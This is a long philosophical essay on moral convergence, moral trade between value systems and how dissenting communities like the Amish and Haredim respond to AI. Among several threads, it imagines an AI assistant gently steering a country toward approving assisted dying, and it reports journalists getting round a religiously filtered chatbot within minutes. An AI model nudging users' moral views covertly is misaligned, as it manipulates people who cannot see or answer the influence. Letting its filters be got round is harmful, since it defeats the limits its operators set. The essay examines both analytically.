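In 1852, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints publicly announced its doctrine of plural marriage, the marriage of one man to several women. According to UEN (the Utah Education Network), the threat of arrest had driven many Church leaders into hiding by the 1880s, and the Church's president, John Taylor, died in hiding. An 1887 law let the federal government seize Church property. It also took the vote from the women of Utah, thousands of whom had publicly defended polygamy. According to Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, the crucial blow was Davis v. Beason in 1890, when the Supreme Court upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote even to Mormons who merely believed in the doctrine.

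Taylor's successor, Wilford Woodruff, at first supported polygamy. In September 1890 he issued the Manifesto, which advised members to "refrain from contracting any marriages forbidden by the law of the land" but did not call polygamy wrong. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016) attributes both the beginning and the end of the practice to revelation. Outsiders can't test that claim, but the order of events suggests that Woodruff wouldn't have issued the Manifesto in 1890 without the prosecutions.

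If the Church had kept polygamy, it would have lost its property and its members would have lost their political rights. Giving it up was painful for many families, but the Church and its members stood to lose more by keeping it, so the change does not pass the test of sacrifice.

The best evidence that the Church gave up polygamy out of conviction is that the change lasted. Members in 1890 generally accepted the Manifesto as the work of God, according to the Church essay in B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Gospel Topics Essay from the Church discusses post-manifesto polygamy* (2023), though its full implications took time to emerge. Some leaders went on approving new plural marriages until a firmer ban in 1904. The Church has prohibited polygamy for over a century, and it kept the ban when Utah reduced bigamy between consenting adults to a minor offence in 2020. However, some of those who disagreed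 left or faced expulsion and formed separate groups that still practise polygamy, so agreement inside the Church partly reflects who remained.

Most Mormons may now sincerely reject polygamy, and there are good arguments for their view, especially those based on equality between husbands and wives. But the events of 1890 add almost nothing to those arguments.

### When the signs conflict

Governments used force in both cases. British sailors stopped ships from carrying captives but left planters free to publish defences of slavery, while the Idaho law punished people for their beliefs. Force can also bring new people into an argument. Freed slaves, for example, could testify and petition far more easily than slaves could. Coercion counts most heavily against an agreement when it shuts people out of the argument. Opponents of polygamy could reply that they were freeing wives, which is a serious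 point for girls whose families pushed them into marriage. But a government that wanted to hear from those wives had little reason to take away their votes.

In the Mormon case, the cause of the change suggests homogenization, while its persistence suggests convergence. Each sign of convergence rules out a different rival explanation of the agreement, so it helps to ask which rival is most plausible. If the agreement persists, that rules out continuing fear but not a thorough upbringing. If people agree against their own interests, that rules out self-interest but not obedience. Persistence is therefore the right sign to check for whether today's Mormons secretly want polygamy back, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether the Church discovered in 1890 that polygamy was wrong.

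### A population that adopts its chatbot's view

Suppose that the government jailed nobody in the country where 95% came to approve of assisted dying, but most people there had discussed the question with the same AI assistant, which leaned gently towards approval.

This agreement fails the test of independence, since ten million conversations with one model are little better as evidence than a few. It seems to pass the test of reasons, because everyone can repeat the assistant's arguments, which may be good, but being able to give reasons for a view doesn't show that the reasons caused it. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, people moved towards whichever side the researchers had chosen.

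Researchers could check whether AI assistants are producing a country's agreement on assisted dying by giving one group of undecided people an assistant that leans towards approval and another group an assistant that leans against it. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second end up approving, the assistant's lean accounts for the 50-point difference. If the figures are 76% and 72%, people are mostly responding to something else. A large gap would show that the country's agreement is no reason to think assisted dying is right, but it wouldn't show that assisted dying is wrong.

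The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed a natural version of this experiment. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Cohen had studied at Oxford, and realised that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. He could notice this only because there were two universities to compare, and people who all share one assistant have no such comparison.

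Opponents of assisted dying could still speak freely in this country, but the assistant would answer their arguments in millions of private conversations that they could not hear or reply to. Most people would also lose nothing by changing their minds, while old and disabled people who fear pressure to die could lose something, so their agreement would be much stronger evidence of moral convergence than the healthy majority's. The new view's persistence would also be hard to interpret. If the country changed its laws and school lessons to match the view, people might keep it long after they stopped using the assistant.

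The Mormons knew who was pressuring them, and some resisted. Users of a friendly assistant may not feel any pressure, so the absence of coercion is only weak evidence that they have learned something.

### Whether the signs assume the values of open societies

A strict religious community might reject this whole approach. If its members believe that God speaks through their elders, they would see obedience as the way to learn what is right, and encouraging dissent as like encouraging patients to ignore their doctors. *Vindicating moral progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) raises the general problem that even if moral standards exist, someone must decide which to use when judging progress.

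The signs don't automatically favour liberal conclusions. Forethought lists Germany and Japan's embrace of democratic values after 1945 among its examples of pressure turning into belief, so the test of causes initially counts against a change that most liberals welcome. The signs would favour a monastery whose members had heard its critics, could leave, and still chose obedience. The main premise, that people judge badly in their own favour, isn't held only in open societies either. Imperial China employed officials whose duty was to criticise other officials and even the emperor, although some emperors punished them for it.

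Part of the objection still holds. Kitcher requires people to treat one another as equals, a moral assumption that a believer in caste would reject. He also derives his method partly from abolition, feminism and the gay rights movement, which he already counts as progress. Someone who started from different examples might derive a different method. Anderson's reliance on the history of abolition has the same weakness.

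A more modest test is whether people harmed by a norm can object, and whether their objections reach those who could change it. Hierarchical societies can pass this test. If a community fails it, outsiders should treat its agreement as unproven, without concluding that its values are false.

### What to keep after people agree

Buchanan and Powell argue that because people can be wrong about morality, we should be wary of any fixed account of what it requires. Even agreement that shows every sign of being genuine could be wrong, and a society can guard against this without giving up much.

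Keeping records is the cheapest safeguard. The records should include the losing side's arguments in its own words and testimony from people who lived under both arrangements. Records also protect correct conclusions. Mill warned that a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it, and people who have forgotten why their ancestors abolished slavery may have no answer when somebody proposes a new form of it. If AI models helped produce the agreement, the archive should also keep working copies of those models and of competing models that were trained differently, so that later researchers can test how much the models' biases influenced the agreement.

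People should also remain free to reopen the question, which doesn't require reopening the practice. A country can allow someone to publish a defence of slavery while still banning slavery. Kitcher adds that societies should periodically review the restrictions they place on people even when nobody complains, because false consciousness may explain the silence.

Small groups that still live by a rejected view can also preserve skills that are hard to learn from records, such as the farming village's way of reaching agreement. If everyone involved is a freely consenting adult, as in some plural marriages, leaving the group alone does little harm and keeps the alternative available. But a community of slaveholders could preserve its way of life only by keeping slaves, so society must rely on the archive alone for knowledge of slavery.

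## How minority values could shape the future through trade

A small group that still lives by a rejected view might shape the future without persuading anybody, if it has something that others want.

### Exchanges between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer, and she gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to the poor but eats meat for convenience, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul thinks the extra few hundred dollars a year is well worth a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, though neither has changed the other's mind.

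People can trade even if they hold opposite views on an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to give the money to Oxfam. Both can gain from this trade even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own side, while Oxfam would receive $2,000. Both gain if each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

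Such deals are rare, which Ord attributes mainly to a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and she can't know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. A deposit that Paul forfeits if he cheats would discourage cheating, but it wouldn't show what he would have done otherwise. Voters have had some success with such deals. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe states. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if no money changed hands.

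### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea of trade to space. Suppose most people have common-sense moral views and would be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

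Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the majority owns 99% of each while the minority owns 1%. The home galaxy accounts for 99.9% of what the majority cares about, while the minority values all galaxies equally. Without trade, the majority gets 99% of what it wants and the minority gets 1%. If they trade so that the majority owns the whole home galaxy and the minority owns the other 999, each gets 99.9% of what it wants.

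Other deals would also benefit both sides. The majority could take the whole home galaxy and give the minority just 20 of the others, which would still double what the minority had. Whether the minority ends up with 2% or 99.9% depends on how the two sides bargain. The minority would do better if the distant galaxies had many separate owners who competed to sell them.

A minority can bargain only if it survives until the bargaining starts and holds some resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. The parties must also be able to enforce the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find deals that people would miss. They mostly imagine the bargaining happening before people settle distant galaxies, over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

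The parties also have to want different things. One group may want planets it can live on while another wants to protect beautiful regions of space, or one may want benefits now while another is happy to wait. Some groups can even share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. People with similar views can make worse trading partners than people with very different ones. Two religions that value worship but worship different gods have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with environmentalists.

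Some value systems can also be satisfied with very few resources. The farming village of 300 would be content with its valley and its school, which are a tiny fraction of what a rich civilisation would have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity should aim to set aside the small share of resources needed to satisfy such views.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, made an earlier case for compromise between groups competing for total control. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most wild habitats to prevent the suffering in them. Both are racing to control the first AGI, and the winner will impose its values. If each has a 50% chance, and victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, each side's expected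 value is 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the two sides could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Each side might value that outcome at 60, and neither would risk losing everything.

The terms of a trade depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning a fight, a standard bargaining rule would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 if they fought. Tomasik accepts that in such bargains "might makes right", so a minority gets no better terms for having the right values. He also warns small movements that expect to grow against settling too early for too little.

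Part of the gain from trade comes from certainty. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself would much rather have a guarantee of it than a tiny chance of ruling the universe. But someone who thinks a giant brain's value rises with the square of its size would rather gamble, because a 50% chance of using all matter, M, has an expected value of M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks views that favor gambling in this way are rare.

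A forum discussion, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), considers an agreement that the United States and China could make early, while neither knows which of them will win. The agreement could secure each country some minimum influence over the future. One commenter would prefer the two countries to build a single superintelligence together, because rival powers that survive to settle space could fight or threaten each other as well as trade.

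### When both sides want everything

Trade does much less for people who value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with blissful minds, another wants to fill it with monuments to its god, and each owns 50 identical galaxies. Any exchange that gives one group more galaxies leaves the other with fewer, so they cannot both gain by trading galaxies.

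Groups with different values could gain by exchanging different kinds of resources. Tomasik gives the example of one group that needs metal from planets and another that needs energy from stars. Groups could also look for a use of each galaxy that satisfies both. If two equal groups shared 100 galaxies, and every galaxy could be 80% as good as possible on both views, each group would achieve 80 galaxies' worth of value instead of the 50 it would get by dividing them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the best use of resources on each view will usually be too specific for a compromise to be worth much. Even a perfect compromise could only double what each of two equal groups achieves.

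Few people today care how anyone uses distant galaxies, and those who do tend to be altruists. This could change once people are so rich that their only unmet wants are insatiable ones, such as the urge to collect galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic in the relevant way, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people with insatiable wants. The other 99 would compete with them for the same galaxies.

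MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor later identified an important exception in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They imagine a million people who own one galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't value other people's copies at all. Acting alone, each person fills their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them 1,000 times better off.

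Each person would do even better by copying themselves while everyone else kept the agreement. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90% must sign, each person can hope that enough others will. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore think a government with the power to tax is the most promising solution. But this kind of cooperation funds goods that many people value a little, so it does nothing for a minority whose values nobody else shares. It could also fund something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

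### Threats

Ord worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. But refusing to make offers won't protect them from someone who has already committed to doing harm unless they pay.

In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about animals, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

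Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the other 99% on good things. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future achieves 99 − 1 = 98% of its potential value. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Some people would weigh bads this heavily because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Others might reach a similar result because the same resources turn out to produce much more misery than happiness.

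Threats are also especially serious on views that limit how much good things can add to the future's value but not how much bad things can subtract. Once the good things approach their limit, more happy worlds can't make up for the harm. Someone with any of these views might prefer a uniform world, where nobody has an opponent to threaten, to one where many value systems bargain.

Most legal systems punish blackmail and threats of violence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these systems don't exclude every threat of this kind, perhaps because such threats are hard to define objectively. If Paul tells Victoria that he will eat meat again unless she keeps donating, he may only be ending a fair deal, but he is closer to an extortionist if he took up meat in order to be paid to stop. They admit that they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public research on threats, partly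 because publicity could encourage people to make them.

### Bans and concentrated power

A majority can also prevent trade by banning what a minority values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs much, but a minority values them highly, and they arguably do little social harm. A future majority might similarly ban the experiences that a minority considers best of all while losing almost nothing itself.

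A minority can sometimes win concessions by bargaining. Small parties that hold the balance of power often support a government's bills in return for the policy they care about most. Offering money may not work so well. Tomasik notes that offers of payment can make people less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred, though they may give it up for something else they hold sacred.

If only a few people hold power, the right values may not be represented in the bargaining at all. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models an auction of space in which most powerholders want only nearby galaxies. A few people with the right values then divide the distant galaxies with a few rivals who want them for incompatible purposes, and the value of the future equals the first group's share. If one powerholder in 10,000 has the right values and another one in 10,000 is a rival,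 the expected value is as follows:

| Number of powerholders | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Adding more powerholders makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise it above 50%. Across several such models, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, before counting other reasons to spread power, such as fairness. Those figures depend on guesses about how common each type of person is. They also assume that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random, whereas colleagues who seized power together would probably be much more alike.

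### MacAskill's revised estimate

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and that further analysis lowered it to 5–10%.

This estimate is one author's judgement, not the result of a calculation. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill says that partial convergence and trade bring the expected value comfortably above 1% "at least when putting s-risks to the side". This is a large exception. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and threats between value systems are one way such suffering could arise.

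### What trade adds to the portfolio argument

In the earlier model of 20 equally likely value systems, a divided world had an expected value of 5% if nobody changed their mind. Trade would raise this to about 58% if it let a minority with the right values achieve 90% of what is possible. But the expected value would stay at 5% if the other systems all wanted the same resources for different purposes.

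Trade can't represent values that nobody holds. Ord accepts that trades every party approves of could still make the world worse by the true moral standard. He thinks this is unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, and adds that if their views pointed away from the truth, moral education would make things worse too. This is a fair defence of trade, but it relies on much of what someone worried about value error doubts.

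Trade also doesn't correct the majority's mistakes. If the majority in the Milky Way treated digital minds as property, a minority that cared about them could pay for better treatment. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could achieve a great deal if improvements were cheap. But the digital minds' protection would then depend on how much the minority could afford, and the money would go to those mistreating them, much as Parliament's compensation went to slaveholders.

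The contracts that would make trade reliable are also a form of lock-in. If the majority traded away 999 galaxies and decided after long reflection that it wanted them back, an unbreakable contract would prevent that. Someone hedging against value error would therefore want agreements that the parties can reopen. But the easier an agreement is to reopen, the less it protects a minority that has already given up its share of the Milky Way.

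## How dissenting communities survive, and who is protected inside them

A *dissenting community* is a group that deliberately lives by values the surrounding society rejects or ignores. It is hard for such a community to survive long enough to bargain, because its children can usually see an easier life outside it. The Amish have managed unusually well. They are Christians descended from the Anabaptists, whom Catholic and Protestant rulers persecuted during the Reformation. Most now live in rural parts of the United States, where they dress plainly and travel by horse and buggy.

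Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish people in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. At those rates, each couple adds about 4.25 members (5 × 0.85) to the next generation, slightly more than twice its own number. The population doubles about every 20 years, even though very few outsiders join.

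### How a church district decides on a technology

The Amish have 3,285 church districts, which are congregations of about 20 to 40 households. Each district sets its own rules, called the *Ordnung* (German for "order"), on dress, transport, tools and much else, so one district may allow what its neighbour forbids.

People often start using a device before there is a rule about it. In 2004 Allen Hoover, who belongs to the Old Order Mennonites, a group related to the Amish, began selling computers that could do word processing and accounts but couldn't connect to the internet. He told The Inquirer (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026) that he never asked the church for permission and that people lined up at his booth. Once a device is in use, members and ministers see how it affects families and the congregation. They can also see how it has already affected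 their non-Amish neighbours.

Twice a year, before communion, the members review the Ordnung together. The historian Steven Nolt says in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that bishops cannot decide for the church but can affect how fast it changes. MIT Technology Review describes bishops as more powerful, setting limits on the size of businesses. Both accounts may be right, since districts differ and members may seldom want to oppose a respected bishop. A congregation normally holds communion only when its members are at peace with one another, so a serious dispute can delay it. The church may eventually expel someone who keeps breaking a settled rule.

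Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, writes that the Amish require every technology to reinforce their traditions, not merely to be compatible with them. Saving labour is not enough reason to adopt one. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explained to Michigan Public (2013) that people who see life as a pilgrimage to heaven don't want to become too embedded in this world. Members therefore ask whether a device will keep families and neighbours together or draw them into life outside the community.

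The telephone caused one of the worst disputes. It was the main issue in an early twentieth-century split in which a fifth of the members left, according to a 1999 Wired report reproduced in Humanist's *13.0129 thoughtful deliberations on technology*. Some communities later accepted telephones for calling doctors and vets but kept them out of the house. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) describes a Maryland farmer who shares a landline with two other families. The phone is two minutes' walk from his home, so he can make necessary calls without having dinner interrupted.

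Most Amish people are allowed to ride in cars but not to own them. Traveling by horse keeps work, relatives and church within a few miles. In Amish America's *NYT: In Amish Country, The Future Is Calling*, a worker near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, explained, "Not using cars is a way of keeping us together."

Districts treat electricity similarly, typically refusing a connection to the public grid but allowing batteries, diesel engines or compressed air. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* explains that carpenters were losing business to industrial rivals and might have had to work for outsiders, so their churches allowed air-powered sanders. Inverters, which turn battery power into household current, are harder to judge because, as Peaceful Societies points out, the same current could run a television.

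These compromises distinguish using a machine from owning it, and the workplace from the home. A smartphone defeats both distinctions because it fits in a pocket and combines the telephone with the television. The limits were under strain even before smartphones were common. In The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, who wrote *Virtually Amish*, describes a "black-box phone", a landline handset that connects to the mobile network and runs off a car's cigarette lighter. Hoover says that Amish people in Lancaster County have found loopholes that let them carry smartphones, and he expects a big split.

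His own computers show that a district can't always reverse a trial. Some communities banned them, but more often, he says, a community accepted them, wanted more programs, built its own machines and eventually ended up on the internet.

### Amish people and chatbots

AI is now going through the same process. Erik German visited the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). One congregation there bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power, electric bicycles and filtered internet. Its minister, Daniel Wengerd, used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine's note, and she noticed that it didn't sound like him.

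A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have used generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of around 40,000. But Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells how Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, researched an excavating machine by calling ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. A congregation that regulates devices may find that a device it approved years ago gives members access to a new service.

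Amish people who use AI do so mainly for business. In Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metalwork, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His 19-year-old cousin John likes that he can use the chatbot only at work, because he can't lie in bed asking it questions.

### Haredi rulings

Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have reacted much more strongly. The Skver Hasidic movement banned AI in 2023 in a ruling that named OpenAI, according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. A few days later, a Hasid in Brooklyn created Kosher.Chat, a chatbot meant to give answers that suit Orthodox users, The Jerusalem Post reported. That June, 25 prominent rabbis signed a proclamation against chatbots.

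The rulings became more detailed in 2026. In January the heads of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas (religious colleges) met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and agreed to call a communal fast. They had learned that people could reach AI by ordinary calls and text messages, so a "kosher" phone without a browser no longer kept it out. In Israel a rabbinical committee can block such numbers, but Israel National News reports that the United States has no equivalent. Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, also describes worries that people used to a flattering chatbot may cope badly with friction at home, and that students who get a commentary at the push of a button miss the toil that makes study holy.

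In February the Gur movement prohibited all dialogue with AI, even for earning a living. The movement still allows supervised tools that only produce an output, such as an image, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*. The letter announcing the ban complained that many people had found in AI a "new, available and convenient friend". Israel National News also reported that in May the leader of the Satmar movement told followers they had to report anyone they knew had access to AI.

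Chabad, another Hasidic movement, took the opposite course. Its representatives asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel says the chatbot is mainly for study and shouldn't replace a rabbi.

Gur's rule and John Wengerd's habit both allow AI as a tool and are meant to keep it from becoming a companion. They differ in who decides and who can check. Members of an Amish district help make the rule, and the district is small enough for them to notice what their neighbours are doing. Gur's rabbis wrote one rule for followers in several countries. Obedience among Haredim in general seems poor. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it about religious law, according to NEWSru.co.il. Such a survey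 probably attracts people who are already online, so the true figure could be much lower.

### What these communities depend on

The Amish refuse to fight, but they live in a country with a large army. They also use the country's hospitals and sell to its customers. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service, from schooling up to the age of sixteen and from Social Security.

Exemptions last only as long as the host society agrees to them. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that an Amish carpenter, Edwin Lee, had to pay Social Security taxes for his Amish employees, and Congress didn't exempt such employers until 1988. In 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government no longer had any legal basis for exempting yeshiva students as a group from the draft.

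This weakens the communities' value as a hedge. Although Amish values may be largely independent of the majority's, the Amish still depend on the host society to survive. If that society collapsed or became intolerant, its dissenting communities might not survive.

Advanced AI could also take away these communities' income. Many Amish families have moved from farming into small businesses, and they need money for land, property taxes and hospital bills. If machines could build a shed for less than the price of the wood, Amish builders would have to rely on customers who wanted something handmade. Families could grow more of their own food, but a population that doubles every 20 years keeps needing more land, and it might have to compete for that land with the owners of the machines.

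Cheap machine labour might also ease the pressure on the Amish to relax their rules. Hoover and Ian Wengerd both say that members need computers to stay in business. A community that no longer had to compete would have less reason to accept computers, provided it had enough land or some other income. The state could supply that income, but the Amish have traditionally refused public welfare so that members would rely on one another. Haredi families might adapt more easily to state support, because many of the men already study instead of working. They would then depend even more on the goodwill of voters who don't share their values.

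### A private adviser for every member

Losing members could be more dangerous than losing customers. If Amish couples kept having five children but only 40% joined the church, each couple would add 5 × 0.4 = 2 members to the next generation, just enough to replace themselves, and growth would stop. Retention would have to fall by more than half before the Amish began to shrink. A community with two or three children per family has hardly any such margin.

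Nobody has measured how AI affects retention, but *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) shows how it might make leaving easier. Journalists tested a chatbot behind the strictest level of religious filtering at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, an Israeli city with a large Haredi population. They got round the restrictions within minutes. Writing as a yeshiva student attracted to men, they received warnings about conversion therapy, contacts for support groups and encouragement to rely less on the community. Malki, 21, who left an insular Hasidic group about a year earlier, told Spiriton that she couldn't imagine having left without AI. She didn't dare contact the organisations that help people leave, because she had grown up believing they were monstrous.

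The journalists were trying to defeat the filter, and one woman's story is little evidence of how many people will follow her. Others might use a chatbot to settle their doubts and stay, especially if their community supplied it. Even so, members who take their problems to a machine need one another less. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who opposes AI, recalls a man who said his wife had stopped talking to him because she confided in a chatbot. Chuta also fears that a system listing every rabbinic opinion will lead people to choose the easiest.

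A rabbi trying to preserve his community has reason to block these conversations, but they may be the only safe way for someone like Malki to find out that she can leave.

### The children in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The US Supreme Court faced a version of this conflict in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, kept their children at home after the eighth grade, when the children were fourteen or fifteen. A county court fined each father $5.

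The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for children preparing for Amish life, while exposure to worldly values at that age threatened the community. Part of his opinion resembles the portfolio argument. He wrote that there can be "no assumption that today's majority is 'right'" and the Amish wrong, and recalled that medieval religious orders had preserved important values by isolating themselves.

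Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He accepted the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, but not for the other two children, who had not testified. He argued that a child who leaves school at fourteen may lose the chance to become a pianist or an astronaut, and that courts should hear from children old enough to have a view. Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that there was no evidence that any child disagreed with them.

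Burger's argument about schooling is stronger for children who stay in their community than for the 15% or so who leave, and nobody can identify those who will leave when they are fourteen. Douglas's remedy is also limited, because a teenager who has known only one way of life may find it hard to contradict her parents in court, and she may want something different at twenty.

### Protecting the group or protecting its members

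In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of minority claim. *External protections* shield the group from decisions by the larger society, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up its land. *Internal restrictions* limit the freedom of the group's own members to question or abandon its customs. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support many external protections, because people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices, but should oppose internal restrictions. A rule that let the Satmar schools run themselves would be an external protection, while the duty to report a neighbour's use of AI is an internal restriction.

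A single rule can both protect a community from outsiders and restrict its own members. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders but not to the children of men who did. The rule limited the number of people with a claim on the tribe's land, and it penalised women for their choice of husband. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts had no authority to hear the case under the law the plaintiffs relied on. Kymlicka's distinction between protection and restriction identifies what is wrong with the rule, but not who may correct it. He is reluctant to let a majority impose liberal rules on an indigenous people by force.

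Susan Moller Okin thought he had conceded too much. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she argued that cultural customs are often about controlling women, and that most of this control happens at home, where it doesn't show up in formal rules. A group might grant women every civil right and still teach girls that they exist to serve their husbands. Okin's example was France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives. When reporters asked the wives, many said they hated the arrangement. She concluded that governments should consult women, especially younger ones, before granting a group any special rights, and that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed.

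Okin's critics replied that she treated minority women as victims who couldn't judge their own lives, and paid too little attention to women who reinterpret their traditions from within. The criticism is a fair reason not to assume what these women want, but it supports her proposal to ask them.

Kukathas rejects special rights for groups and also rejects most interference with them. He argues from freedom of association that if people may live together on terms they accept, the state has no right to require those terms to be liberal, as long as members can leave. He denies that people are unfree just because they would lose a lot by leaving. A generous salary, for example, gives an employee more to lose by quitting but doesn't trap them in the job.

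Kukathas's best argument is that a state strong enough to reform every illiberal community will sometimes use that power terribly, and that the majority will usually decide which communities need reform. Australian governments took many thousands of Aboriginal children from their families in the twentieth century, often claiming that it was for the children's good. But his view also allows a community to leave its children with so little education that they could hardly survive outside it. The comparison with a salary fails for these children because, unlike an employee, they never chose to join.

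### What makes an exit right real

An *exit right* is a member's effective ability to leave, including the knowledge and means to live outside, so legal permission alone isn't enough. Malki could legally leave at any time, but she first had to learn that ordinary people lived outside.

Money can be as great an obstacle to leaving. Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, own all their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Manitoba colony had expelled men for joining another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. They left with nothing after years of work, because Canada's Supreme Court ruled that they had agreed to the colony's rules.

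Leaving can also mean losing one's family. The Amish baptise adults, and they generally shun people who leave after baptism but not those who never joined. This gives young people a real choice before they can face the heaviest penalty, although they make it after only eight years of school. Okin added in a later essay that girls are often less able to leave than their brothers, because they tend to get less schooling, marry younger and learn to put their families first.

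The Amish retention rate can't show whether leaving is a realistic choice. If 85% of young people join, they may love the life or fear leaving it. Retention tends to be highest in the strictest groups, which fits both explanations, since strict groups may inspire more commitment and also make the outside world more daunting.

Governments could make leaving easier without closing down anyone's way of life. They could require schools to teach the national language and enough mathematics to find work. A small public fund could pay for a former member's first months outside, and courts could make sure parents who leave don't automatically lose their children. Spiriton suggests that AI tutors could help Haredim catch up on the secular subjects their schools leave out. A confidential AI adviser might also help people who are too frightened to phone a charity. But it would have to explain their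 choices without steering them, and current models lean towards the values of people who leave.

### Using people as insurance

Preserving a community so that the rest of humanity can copy it if necessary is troubling because it may treat the community's members merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant held people must never do to others. The Amish, who are trying to get to heaven, might reasonably object to being kept as a backup civilisation. Folly notes in *The News That Stunned the Most Jaded Americans* that outsiders mostly discuss the Amish for the lessons they offer America, although Amish society is rigidly patriarchal. People who regard a community as a national treasure may be reluctant to examine what happens inside it.

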